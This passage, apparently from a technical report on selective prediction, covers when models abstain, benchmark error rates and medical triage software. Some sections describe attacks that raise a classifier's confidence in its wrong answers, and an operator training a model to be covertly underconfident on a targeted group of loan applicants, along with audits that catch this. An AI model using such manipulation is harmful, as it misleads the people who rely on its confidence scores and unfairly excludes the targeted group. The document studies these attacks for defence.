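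### Attacks that change confidence but not answers

The failures described so far were unintentional, but someone who gains from a wrong answer may also tamper with the input. The best-known attacks on image classifiers change an image slightly so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that small changes can instead leave every answer the same but give wrong answers higher confidence scores than right ones. Testing accuracy therefore doesn't detect the attack.

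Researchers attacked two networks that had learned to abstain on CIFAR-10 images. They had full access to the networks, and their changes to the images averaged about one brightness level out of 255.

| Network | Accuracy, before and after | Coverage | Selective risk, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | 64.8% | 0.12% → 7.96% |
| VGG16 | 93.5% | 77.8% | 0.67% → 8.29% |

This is almost the worst that such an attack can do. If the answers stay the same, the attacker can only move existing errors above the threshold, so at a given coverage

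selective risk ≤ overall error rate / coverage

For ResNet18, the limit is the 5.17% error rate divided by the 64.8% coverage, or 7.98%. Nearly all of the network's errors were therefore among the cases it answered after the attack. In the 10,000-case example, the same attack could raise the selective risk at 60% coverage from 0.5% to 16.6% by putting all 1,000 errors among the 6,030 answers. A more accurate model has a lower limit at the same coverage, however badly its confidence score fails.

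The attack also worked without access to the target network, but it required larger changes to the images. On ImageNet, it raised one network's average selective risk over all levels of coverage from 7% to 46%. Averaging five networks gave some protection, but their average risk still rose from 6% to between 29% and 38%, depending on which other networks the attacker used to prepare the images.

The method is harder to use because the attacker must know which answers are right, but some attacks don't require this knowledge. In Galil and El-Yaniv's example of a lender, a malicious attacker could aim for high confidence in every approval, whether or not the borrower will repay.

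These figures don't transfer directly to language models, because words can't be changed by small amounts the way brightness can. But changes in wording can also produce confident errors, as harmless introductions did in Simhi and colleagues' experiments.

#### Training against attacks

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images as well as ordinary ones. Galil and El-Yaniv tried their attack on a network trained this way and found that the training gave little protection. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) examines the related problem of how well such networks abstain under attacks that try to change the answer. These attacks could shift each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255.

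Networks that were more accurate under attack did not always have better confidence scores. One training method raised average accuracy over clean and attacked images from the basic method's 68.1% to 69.9%, but made selective prediction slightly worse. Under attack, networks trained with three strong methods could answer only 26%, 23% and 18% of images at a 5% error rate.

Sournac and colleagues' own method, evidential adversarial training, trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class. The relative amounts give the class probabilities, and the total is another measure of certainty. The training penalises any change in this evidence between an image and its attacked version, which is meant to keep both the answer and the confidence stable.

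They measured the result by the probability that an answer is both accepted and wrong, averaged over all thresholds. The new method scored 6.52% on clean and attacked images combined, compared with 7.68% for the best earlier method. They also report a substantial gain in coverage at a fixed error rate.

Most of the remaining loss comes from wrong answers, which better ranking cannot correct. With the simplest of the four ways of preparing the training images, the new network was right on 55% of the attacked images. At that accuracy, a perfect ranking would score ½ × 0.446², or 10.0%, and the network scored 10.7%. The best earlier method scored 11.3%, and a perfect ranking of its answers would have scored 9.7%. The loss due to poor ranking therefore fell by about half, from 1.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

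The defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The new network classified 88% of them correctly, compared with 93% for the smaller network in *ShiftGuard*, which was trained without any defence. The main tests used attacks meant to change the answer, so it is uncertain how well the method would resist an attack that alters only the confidence.

### What theory guarantees against arbitrary inputs

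*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proved that a learner that may abstain can limit its errors even if an adversary knows everything about the learner and can replace any number of the test cases with anything.

A threshold can't give such a guarantee. An adversary who finds one input that produces a confident error can submit it a thousand times, and a system that handles each case separately will answer every time. Goldwasser and colleagues' learner therefore processes the whole batch of unlabelled test cases before selecting which to answer, so a thousand near-copies of one case stand out.

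Suppose a machine's temperature is dangerous within one unknown range, and all 10,000 readings in the training data were safe. The dangerous range could lie in any gap between neighbouring readings, so a learner that must never make an error, like Rivest and Sloan's, would have to decline almost every new reading. Goldwasser and colleagues allow up to k errors. Their learner declines the readings in any gap that contains more than k new ones, and calls the others safe. Since the dangerous range fits inside a single gap, at most k of these answers can be wrong. Readings from the same source as the training data rarely put more than k in one gap, so the learner declines few of them.

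For more complicated rules, the learner works as follows:

1. Find a rule that fits the training examples.
2. Look for another rule that agrees with it on all the training examples but disagrees on many of the test cases.
3. Decline the test cases on which the two rules disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining cases until no such rule exists, and then answer them.

The true rule also fits all the training examples. If it disagreed with the learner's rule on many of the remaining cases, the search would not have ended, so few of the answers can be wrong.

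#### The price in data and coverage

With n labelled examples and n test cases, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The share of test cases that the learner answers wrongly, and the share of genuine cases that it would decline, are both at most

√((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here, d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the possible rules can label in every possible way. For a single range, d is 2. With 10,000 examples and a δ of 5%, the limit is 7.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 111 million labelled examples and as many test cases.

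Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no learner can do much better in general, because for some kinds of rule, errors plus unnecessary rejections are at least proportional to √(d/n). In ordinary learning, where the test cases come from the same source as the training cases, the error rate can fall roughly in proportion to d/n. Lowering the limit tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as much data against an adversary, compared with about ten times as much in ordinary learning.

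The limit on errors is a share of all test cases, so the selective risk, which counts only answered cases, can be much higher. If an adversary replaces most of a batch and the learner declines 80% of it, errors in 7.6% of the batch would be 38% of the answers. The learner can decline a share of the batch as high as the share the adversary replaced plus the error limit.

The guarantee also requires that the labels are clean, that the true rule is among those the learner considers, and that this rule stays the same between training and use. If the best available rule has an error rate of η, no learner can guarantee errors and rejections below a level proportional to √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) extends the approach to other tasks such as linear regression. It repeats this limit and describes the right way to model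 the noisy case as unclear.

The formula guarantees nothing for a language model. If d were a billion, ten billion labelled examples would still give a limit far above 100%. Waiting for a whole batch is also impractical when a patient needs an answer now. For such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using the method afterwards, for example to review a day's decisions and flag suspicious groups of inputs.

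Simpler methods for detecting tampered inputs have a poor record. Goldwasser and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which Carlini and Wagner got past all ten proposed methods they examined.

Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that a learner can treat people unequally by declining unfamiliar cases. Commercial systems that guessed gender from photographs were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because the training photographs showed mostly light-skinned people. Declining to classify dark-skinned people would avoid many errors but leave them without the service. The researchers recommend collecting more varied training data instead, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

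### Operators who lower confidence on purpose

A system's operator may want it to abstain on certain people. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a long review that many will abandon. Regulators see few refusals, and the abstentions look to them like caution.

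Rabanser and colleagues showed that an operator can train a model to have low confidence on a chosen group while its answers stay accurate. In one test, the model predicted whether people would repay a loan. The targeted group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted to pay for home improvements, about 2% of the data. The model was right on 93.6% of this group before the manipulation and 93.7% after it. Checking accuracy, overall or within the group, would not have revealed the manipulation.

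The manipulation shows up in the model's calibration, because the model is right much more often than its confidence implies. The proposed audit therefore compares confidence with accuracy on a reference set of labelled cases. It checks each band of confidence separately, since miscalibration in a small group hardly affects the average error. In the loan test, the manipulation raised the average calibration error from 0.9 to only 2.9 percentage points, but the error was 11 points in the band that contained the targeted applicants.

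A dishonest operator could send the auditor false scores. To prevent this, the audit uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the operator prove the scores came from a particular model without revealing its weights. For the loan model, this took 0.42 seconds per reference case on a laptop. For a network that estimated age from photographs, it took about 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per photograph. At that rate, 1,000 photographs would take almost four days, and language models are far larger than that network.

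The audit works only if the reference set includes enough people from the targeted group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of them, the manipulation became much harder to detect. As with separate certificates, the auditor has to think of the group in advance. An operator could also lower the confidence by a smaller amount, which is harder to detect but separates the group less clearly from everyone else.

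Models are often badly calibrated by accident, so failing the audit doesn't prove dishonesty. The audit checks the confidence scores but not the thresholds, so a lender could pass it and still treat certain applicants unfairly by requiring higher scores from them.

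## How many cases can still be automated at strict error targets

Proving a low error rate is of little use if the system declines almost every case. In published experiments, open language models answer roughly half to three quarters of some question sets at error rates of 5% to 10%. On one difficult knowledge test, two of the strongest models get somewhere between 2% and 13% of their answers wrong. Measured error rates below 1% come mostly from medical imaging, where software clears the most obviously normal chest X-rays and mammograms.

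### Selective risk on AA-Omniscience

The most current figures for leading models come from AA-Omniscience, a test on which a model may decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built it for Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models. An automated agent wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each question has one short, exact answer. The models get no documents or search tools, and they are told in the prompt that it is better to abstain than to be wrong.

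Another language model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. On a question about the energy content of coal coke, 24.8 million Btu per ton counts as correct, 25 million as partly correct and 28 million as incorrect.

Let c, p, i and a be the shares of questions with each of these four marks. Artificial Analysis publishes three numbers for each model:

accuracy = c

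net score = 100 · (c − i)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a) = i / (1 − c)

Any two of these measures are enough to calculate the selective risk. The share of wrong answers, i, is c − (net score)/100, or the hallucination rate times (1 − c). If we ignore partly correct answers, coverage is c + i and the selective risk is i / (c + i).

In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong, for a selective risk of 12/91, or 13%. It declined the other 9% or answered them only in part. If all of those were partial answers and counted as errors, the selective risk would be 21%.

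Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guesses far less. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that its rate of 4.2% was the lowest of any model that got at least 45% of the questions right. At exactly 45%, Carbon would have got 0.042 × 55%, or 2.3%, of all questions wrong, for a selective risk of 4.9%. Higher accuracy would make the risk lower. The three best net scores all belong to versions of Fable 5.2, and the third is 64. Carbon can't have scored more than that, so its accuracy was at most about 66%, which would give a selective risk of 2.1%. Its selective risk was therefore between 2.1% and 4.9%, with 47% to 67% of the questions answered.

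The table gives the same calculation for several models. Those above Fable 5.2 took the original version of the test.

| Model | Date | Accuracy | Coverage | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 36% | 67% | 49% | 46% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 2025 | 39% | 88% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 16% | 38% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | September 2026 | 63% | 82% | 51% | 23% |
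| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | September 2026 | 50% | 58% | 15% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | December 2026 | 79% | 91% | 57% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | November 2026 | 45–66% | 47–67% | 4.2% | 2–5% |

The figures for Astra and Argon come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The two versions of the test are not directly comparable. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm dropped questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version, so the fall in selective risk since 2025 is probably larger than it looks.

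#### Why the hallucination rate is a different number

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. People who read an answer need to know the selective risk, which is the share of wrong answers among those the model gave. Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest hallucination rates in 2025 because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. But it could answer so few correctly that 58% of the answers it gave were wrong. GPT-5's selective risk was slightly lower, although its hallucination rate was three times as high. Argon and Fable 5.2 have the same selective risk, although their hallucination rates are 15% and 57%.

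Voss misreads Carbon's 4.2% as an error floor for systems in use. The figure is the number of wrong answers divided by a total that excludes every question Carbon got right. It also comes from one model at one setting. The prompt lets each model decide when to abstain, so the test gives only one point on each model's risk-coverage curve, and a threshold on a good confidence score might reach a lower error rate.

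The scoring does little to encourage that, because the net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer and adds one for a right answer. That penalty corresponds to a confidence target of 50% under Kalai and colleagues' formula, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A 99% target would subtract 99 points for each error. Fable 5.2 would then score about −1,100 per hundred questions and Carbon between −76 and −184, while a model that declined every question would score zero.

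The test is also too small for strict targets. If Carbon had answered 47% of the 3,000 questions without error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would still be 0.2%. A language model marks the answers, and its marking errors would dominate any result near that level.

### From hard questions to a system in use

AA-Omniscience can't predict how often a deployed system will be wrong, mainly because its questions are deliberately hard. Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the set was hard enough, and they warn against applying their groupings of models to questions of a different difficulty.

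How much this matters depends on the mix of questions. Suppose nine in ten of the questions a system receives are routine, and it answers all of these with an error rate of 0.1%. The last tenth are as hard as AA-Omniscience. With Fable 5.2's results on the hard questions, the overall selective risk is

(0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 12%) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.91) = 1.3%

With Carbon's, it is between 0.24% and 0.34%. If only one question in a hundred is hard, Fable's figure falls to 0.22%. Nearly all of the first figure comes from the hard tenth of questions, so a benchmark result is useful only if the operator knows how common hard questions are.

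Tools also affect error rates. A system that can look up a drug's dose doesn't have to remember it, but it can still find the wrong page or misread the right one. FACTS, a set of benchmarks from Google DeepMind (2025), separately scores questions answered from memory and questions answered with a search engine. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 35% from memory and by 55% with search, so progress on one is a poor predictor of progress on the other.

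GPT-5 abstained sparingly on the same benchmarks. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that it declined 13% of the questions and got 64.3% of the rest right, or 55.7% of the total. Abstaining lowered its error rate by at most 8 percentage points, from 44% to 36%, and only if it would have gotten every declined question wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 45% of the questions that tested memory.

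Most evidence from real use includes a count of errors but not the total number of uses. Voss cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 American court cases with citations invented by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, sanctions exceeded $110,000 after lawyers submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. These errors do get past the people who are supposed to check for them. But nobody knows how many filings AI helped write, so the count can't be turned into an error rate, and some of the increase must come from more lawyers using the tools.

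### Open models at a fixed error rate

Papers on selective prediction fix the error rate and then measure coverage, which is what an operator with an error target needs to know. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* reports coverage this way for five small open models. Its best result is the increase described earlier, from 0.9% to 46.3% of school science questions at a 10% error rate. That increase is less impressive when compared with the result for a third score, the sum of the answer's log-probabilities.

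The table shows the coverage of Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, the set of science questions, and on TruthfulQA, the set built around common misconceptions.

| Confidence score | ARC, 20% errors | ARC, 10% errors | TruthfulQA, 20% errors | TruthfulQA, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 2.6% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Model's check of its own answer | 66.6% | 46.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
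| Sum of log-probabilities | 67.9% | 33.4% | 35.1% | 11.8% |

At a 20% error rate on ARC, the plain sum does as well as the model's check of its own answer, without running the model a second time. The self-check does better only at the stricter rate. On TruthfulQA, the self-check is almost useless. Part of the sum's advantage there may come from selecting better answers, because each scoring method selects its own answer, while the self-check judges the answer selected by the average.

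Qwen2.5-7B got 60.2% of the ARC questions right, so a confidence score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would have let it answer 60.2/0.9, or 67%, of them at a 10% error rate. The self-check let it answer about two thirds as many. At the same error rate, the other models could answer far fewer questions with the self-check: 9.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 7.3% for Microsoft's Phi-2, and about 0.1%, or one question, each for TinyLlama and a distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters.

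These results benefit from hindsight because the paper chose each threshold using the same questions on which it measured the error rate. The 46.3% is about 540 answers, about 54 of them wrong. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, the exact binomial upper bound on that error rate would be about 12%.

The better results described earlier for other open models were 65% to 72% coverage at a 10% target and about two thirds at 5%. These figures come from different models and questions, so they don't form a single curve. Choosing easy enough questions can produce high coverage at almost any target.

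#### No frontier result at 1%

No published experiment appears to report what share of questions a frontier language model can answer while keeping its error rate on those answers at 1% or less. The closest result comes from the test that also showed DeepSeek-R1's inverted curve, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an error rate of 1.3% on the 30% of questions it was most confident about.

A model can have a low error rate without abstaining if the questions are easy for it. On the benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned, o1's error rate was 0.8% at full coverage, with a 95% upper bound of 1.1%. This shows only that these questions were easy for o1, and an operator would still have to recognise such questions as they come in.

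The literature lacks measurements of coverage at a 0.1% error rate because they require thousands of answered questions with almost perfect labels, and most benchmarks have neither. Researchers also tend to choose questions that models often get wrong, because they can't distinguish between models that all make few errors on a benchmark. A company with a million logged and checked cases could measure this coverage, but it has little reason to publish the result.

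### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Medical imaging has gone further because its targets were strict from the start. Software that clears normal chest X-rays is a selective predictor that can only answer "normal". It gives this answer for the images that look least suspicious and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Coverage is the share of images it clears, and an error is a cleared image that shows an abnormality.

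#### From sensitivity to selective risk

Medical studies usually report neither coverage nor selective risk. They give the sensitivity, which is the share of abnormal images that the software holds back, and the specificity, which here is the share of normal images that it clears. If π is the share of all images that are abnormal, then

coverage = (1 − π) · specificity + π · (1 − sensitivity)

selective risk = π · (1 − sensitivity) / coverage

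Suppose 40% of the images are abnormal, the sensitivity is 99.9%, and the software clears a quarter of the normal images. Out of 10,000 images, it clears 1,500 of the 6,000 normal ones and 4 of the 4,000 abnormal ones. Coverage is 15%, and 4 of the 1,504 cleared images, or 0.27%, show an abnormality. This error rate among cleared images is nearly three times the 0.1% miss rate among abnormal images.

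The result depends heavily on π. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the selective risk is 0.02% in a clinic where 5% of the images are abnormal and 0.67% in a hospital where 63% are. A hospital that chooses software by its sensitivity therefore has to redo this calculation for its own patients.

#### What three studies found

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial program, Oxipit's ChestLink, on the X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner and colleagues, 2024) tested another commercial program on the X-rays of 1,961 patients at several thresholds. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Chest X-rays with No Significant Findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) studied 9,579 X-rays from Finnish primary care.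 All three studies were retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the software.

The last two columns of the table follow from the published counts, or for the three rows from 2024, from the published sensitivities.

| Study | Sensitivity | Normal images cleared | Coverage | Abnormal among the cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2023 | 99.1% | 28.0% | 8.5% | 10 of 130 (7.7%) |
| Finland, 2022 | 99.8% | 36.4% | 17.8% | 9 of 1,701 (0.5%) |
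| Denmark, 2024 | 99.9% | 24.5% | 9.2% | 1 of 180 (0.6%) |
| Denmark, 2024 | 99.0% | 47.1% | 18% | 12 of 356 (3.4%) |
| Denmark, 2024 | 98.0% | 52.7% | 21% | About 24 of 409 (6%) |

The first row shows how high sensitivity can mislead. ChestLink held back 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal images, but 72% of the patients had an abnormal X-ray, and the program cleared so few images that the ten it missed made up one in thirteen of those it cleared. Only one of the ten was a critical finding, so the selective risk for critical findings alone was 0.8%.

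The Finnish result is the strongest evidence here for an error rate below 1%. With 9 errors in 1,701 cleared images, the 95% upper bound is 0.92%. The strictest Danish setting had a similar observed error rate, with 1 error in 180, but its upper bound is 2.6%.

The Finnish labels may miss some errors, however, because two radiologists looked again only at images where the software's "normal" contradicted the original report. An abnormality that both the software and the first radiologist missed would have counted as a correct answer. The second look also raised the number of normal images from 4,451 to 4,644, a change of 2% of the whole set, so the labels are too uncertain to support an error target of 0.1%.

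To reach that target while clearing the same normal images, the Finnish system would need a sensitivity of about 99.97%. Proving that it had reached the target would take 2,995 cleared images without an error, which would require about 17,000 X-rays like those in Finland or 33,000 like those in the strictest Danish setting.

#### How serious the misses were

Of the nine images that the Finnish software wrongly cleared, four showed a slightly enlarged heart, four showed a slight increase in lung density and one showed a small collection of fluid. Keski-Filppula and colleagues judged that these misses would have caused practically no harm.

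Misses are sometimes more serious. In their second study, Plesner and colleagues lowered the software's sensitivity to 87.2%, the same as that of the original radiology reports, and had a specialist grade what each had missed. Both missed 158 of 1,231 abnormal images, but 27 of the software's misses were critical, compared with 14 of those in the reports. At a sensitivity of 95.4% or more, the software missed no more critical findings than the reports did.

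One such system, ChestLink, received European approval in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The program in the 2024 study had no such approval. Plesner and colleagues describe their use of it as off-label and call for a prospective study to confirm the results.

### Clearing low-risk mammograms

Breast screening seems even better suited to abstention, since nearly all the women are healthy. *An Artificial Intelligence–based Mammography Screening Protocol for Breast Cancer* (Lauritzen, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) used the records of 114,421 screenings in Denmark. Doctors found cancer in 1,118 of these women, either at the screening or before the next one was due. A program that cleared everyone would have a selective risk of just under 1% at full coverage, but would find no cancers.

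A fixed error target is therefore a poor guide when the disease is rare. The program has to be judged by how much lower the cancer rate is among the women it clears than among all women, or by the share of women with cancer whom it clears.

*Effect of artificial intelligence-based triaging of breast cancer screening mammograms* (Dembrower, Wåhlin and colleagues, 2020) reports a Swedish simulation of how many cancers software would miss if it cleared different shares of mammograms. If the software had cleared the 60% of women with the lowest scores, it would have missed none of the 347 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. It would have missed one at 70% and nine at 80%. If screening finds cancer in 5 of every 1,000 women, the miss rate at 80% is about one cancer per 6,000 cleared mammograms.

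The calculation counts only cancers that radiologists had caught. Another 200 women in the study had cancers that were found between screenings, and the software may have given some of these women low scores too. Even with no misses in 347 cancers, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.9%.

An older program had a much steeper trade-off. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification of normal exams with artificial intelligence?* (2019), Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues found that clearing 47% of the mammograms would have missed 7% of the cancers. Reducing the missed cancers to 1% meant clearing only 17% of the mammograms.

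Lauritzen and colleagues simulated a complete screening programme in which software cleared low-risk mammograms, recalled the few with the highest scores and left the rest to radiologists. This reduced the number of screenings radiologists had to read by 63%, mostly by clearing them. The programme would have found 779 cancers instead of 791, a net loss of 12. The software may have missed more than 12 of the cancers that radiologists had found, while catching others that they had overlooked.

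Prospective trials have used automation more cautiously. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2023, software scored each mammogram to decide whether one radiologist or two should read it, and showed them suspicious areas. Among 80,033 women, this cut the reading workload by 44% and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with the usual two readers. Even low-scoring mammograms got one human reading, so the trial is good evidence for using the scores to share out work but only indirect evidence for full automation.

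### How steeply coverage falls

The two fields can be compared by how much coverage a system loses each time its error rate halves. When its error rate on the science questions fell from 20% to 10%, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30% of its coverage with the self-check and 51% with the sum of log-probabilities. On TruthfulQA, it lost 66% with the sum. Phi-2 lost 77% on the science questions with the self-check.

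In the 2024 X-ray study, the error rate among cleared images fell from about 6% to 0.6% while coverage fell from 21% to 9%. Coverage therefore fell by about a fifth each time the error rate halved, less than for any of the language models. But the 0.6% figure is based on a single missed image. If the software had missed two, the loss per halving would be 29%, which is no better than Qwen's best result. Dembrower and colleagues' mammograms are a clearer case, because going from nine missed cancers to one reduced coverage by only an eighth.

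The X-ray software also starts with a much lower share of automated cases, because it can only clear normal images, which were 37% of the total in that study. Its curve is flatter than the language model's, but at an error rate of 6% it already declines four images in five.

Several differences probably make the curves flatter in imaging. The software answers one narrow question, and engineers trained its score for that purpose on many labelled images. A language model's log-probabilities are a by-product of learning to predict text. The imaging score is also one-sided, because the program can hold back anything unusual without identifying what is wrong, whereas a language model has to produce the correct answer.

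The kind of error matters at least as much. By checking its own answers, Qwen2.5-7B could answer 46% of the science questions but only 0.3% of the questions about misconceptions at the same error rate. A model that has learned something false tends to confirm it when checking its own answer. An X-ray program can also be confidently wrong about a disease that was rare in its training images, and a study with 1,231 abnormal images would contain few cases of such a disease.

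Unlike the imaging studies, AA-Omniscience doesn't grade errors by severity. Its score counts a wrong date in a business question the same as a wrong fact about a drug. Without that grading, a selective risk of 13% or 2% can't be compared with the limits on dangerous failures that safety engineers use.

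## Declined cases and the error rate of the whole system

When software declines a case, someone else has to answer it and can also be wrong. Selective risk leaves those errors out. If c is coverage, r is the selective risk and h is the fallback's error rate on the declined cases, the error rate over all cases is

total error rate = c · r + (1 − c) · h

Take a task on which people who handle every case get 2% of them wrong. A model takes over the 60% of cases it is most confident about and gets 0.1% of those wrong. The remaining 40% are harder than average, and people get 4% of them wrong. The total is

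0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 4% = 0.06% + 1.6% = 1.66%

Automating most of the work at a strict error rate has removed only about a sixth of the errors. If the model made no errors on the cases it answered, the total error rate would fall only to 1.60%. Reducing the human error rate from 4% to 3.5% would lower the total to 1.46%.

A stricter threshold can even raise the total error rate. Suppose people get 2% of all cases wrong and 4% of the hard ones, which means they get about 0.67% of the easy ones wrong. If a stricter threshold cuts the selective risk to 0.01% and coverage to 40%, people take back a fifth of all cases. They make more errors on these cases than the model did, so the total rises to 1.74%.

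The total error rate is lowest when each case goes to either the automated system or the fallback, whichever is less likely to get it wrong. This is Chow's rule again, with the fallback's chance of error as the threshold for declining a case. Applying it exactly would require knowing that chance for each case, and few organisations measure even the average.

### When the machine's error rate matters

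The model's errors make up a large part of the total when it answers nearly everything or when the fallback is very reliable.

| Situation | Coverage | Selective risk | Fallback's error rate | Total | Model's share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60% | 0.1% | 4% | 1.66% | 4% |
| High coverage | 99% | 0.1% | 4% | 0.14% | 71% |
| Very reliable fallback | 60% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.08% | 75% |

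In the last two rows, halving the selective risk would remove more than a third of all errors, so a lower limit on that risk is a real obstacle to reducing the system's total errors.

The floor also matters if the model's errors do more harm than human ones. In the first row, automation reduces total harm only if an average machine error is less than 6.7 times as harmful as an average human one. In the Danish X-ray study described earlier, the software missed about twice as many critical findings as the radiology reports when both had the same sensitivity. If machine errors were twice as harmful, automation would still reduce total harm in this case. But a model can repeat one confident error on every patient with the same condition, and the harm could then be much larger.

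### How people handle the declined cases

A rough calculation from the same X-ray study shows how far human errors can outnumber the software's. Radiologists missed 158 of 1,231 abnormal images, or 12.8%, in their original reports. At a sensitivity of 99%, the software would clear 356 images, 12 of them abnormal, and radiologists would read the other 1,605. If they still missed 12.8% of the abnormal ones, they would miss about 156, thirteen times as many as the software. The total number of missed abnormal images would rise slightly, from 158 to 168.

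The radiologists' miss rate might fall, however, because abnormal images would make up 76% of what they read, up from 63%, and people generally miss fewer targets when targets are common. A drop from 12.8% to 12.0% would be enough to make up for the software's misses. The same tendency makes people more likely to miss errors when they review the answers a model has accepted, since perhaps one in a thousand is wrong.

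Managers can lose the benefit by cutting staff in proportion to coverage. If an easy case takes one minute and a hard one five, automating the easy 60% of cases removes only 23% of the work. If a department then cuts its staff by 60%, the remaining staff have about half the time they need for each hard case.

People may also defer to the machine. Tan cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that both novices and experts rely too much on automation and that training alone doesn't prevent the resulting errors. Tan also cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations from an AI made people more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong.

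Even occasional deference to the model can cancel the gain from abstention, because the model is often wrong on the cases it declines. In the 10,000-case example, it would have been wrong on 24% of the declined cases. If people adopt its answer without thinking in one declined case out of ten, their error rate on those cases rises from 4% to 6%. The error rate of the whole system becomes 2.5%, which is worse than having no model. The gain disappears once people defer in about one declined case in 24. A simple precaution is to hide the model's answer until the person has recorded a judgement.

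### When nobody can take over in time

A radiologist can read a declined scan an hour later. A car at 110 km/h covers about 30 metres every second, so a driver who needs eight seconds to take over has travelled almost 250 metres by then. If t is the chance that the fallback takes over in time, and h is its error rate when it does, then

failure rate on declined cases = 1 − t · (1 − h)

When t is 70% and h is 10%, declining fails 37% of the time. If failing to act is as bad as acting wrongly, the system should hand over only when its chance of error is above 37%. A 99% confidence threshold, which is sensible for a scan, would make this system hand over even in situations it would have handled correctly 95% of the time.

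To meet a strict target, the automation must then handle almost every case itself. If an operator fails on one demand in ten, as HSE assumes, and the whole system is allowed one failure in 10,000 demands, the automation can pass at most one demand in 1,000 to the operator, even if it never makes an error itself.

Engineers can avoid this limit if the system has a safe state to fall back on. When the two programs in the Gothenburg railway system disagreed, the signals turned red and the trains stopped. Stopping is safe for a train in most places, less so for a car in the fast lane, and impossible for an aircraft in flight. The system can also abstain earlier, for example by refusing to switch on automated driving before a stretch of road it may not handle, but this works only for difficulties it can foresee. Neither measure helps with a confident error, because it triggers no handover.

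### Errors over many steps

In a long automated task, a low error rate per step can still mean that most tasks go wrong. With a 0.1% chance of error at each of 1,000 independent steps, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

Bringing this down to 1% requires an error rate per step of about one in 100,000. Clustered errors would affect fewer tasks, as with the error rate per patient.

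Abstention is harder to use here because declined steps add up too. An agent that declines 1% of its steps stops for help ten times in an average task and finishes without stopping in about one of every 23,000 tasks. At the 60% coverage of the first example, it would stop 400 times per task.

Checks help more. If a check after each step catches 90% of the errors and the agent then redoes those steps correctly, the chance of a remaining error falls from 63% to under 10%. A perfect check of the finished work removes all the errors, but the agent has to start again whenever the work fails the check. This takes an average of 2.7 attempts, or about 2,700 steps. Checking after every hundred steps and repeating only the failed part takes about 1,100 steps.

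These savings depend on a second attempt being able to succeed where the first failed. An agent with a self-consistent error will repeat it, and the check will reject the work each time. The task then stalls, which is better than finishing with a wrong result. Recovery also requires steps that someone can undo, so an agent that sends payments or deletes files needs a check before it acts.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example of what checking makes possible. If each of its 17 million lines had independently had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, the chance of a flawless proof would have been about one in 24 million. With the proof checker, faulty steps could be found and replaced.

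### Requiring coverage as well as a low error rate

Most certificates for selective prediction limit the error rate and leave coverage to turn out as it may. In October 2026, Tan proposed a requirement that covers both. A calibration procedure meets it if

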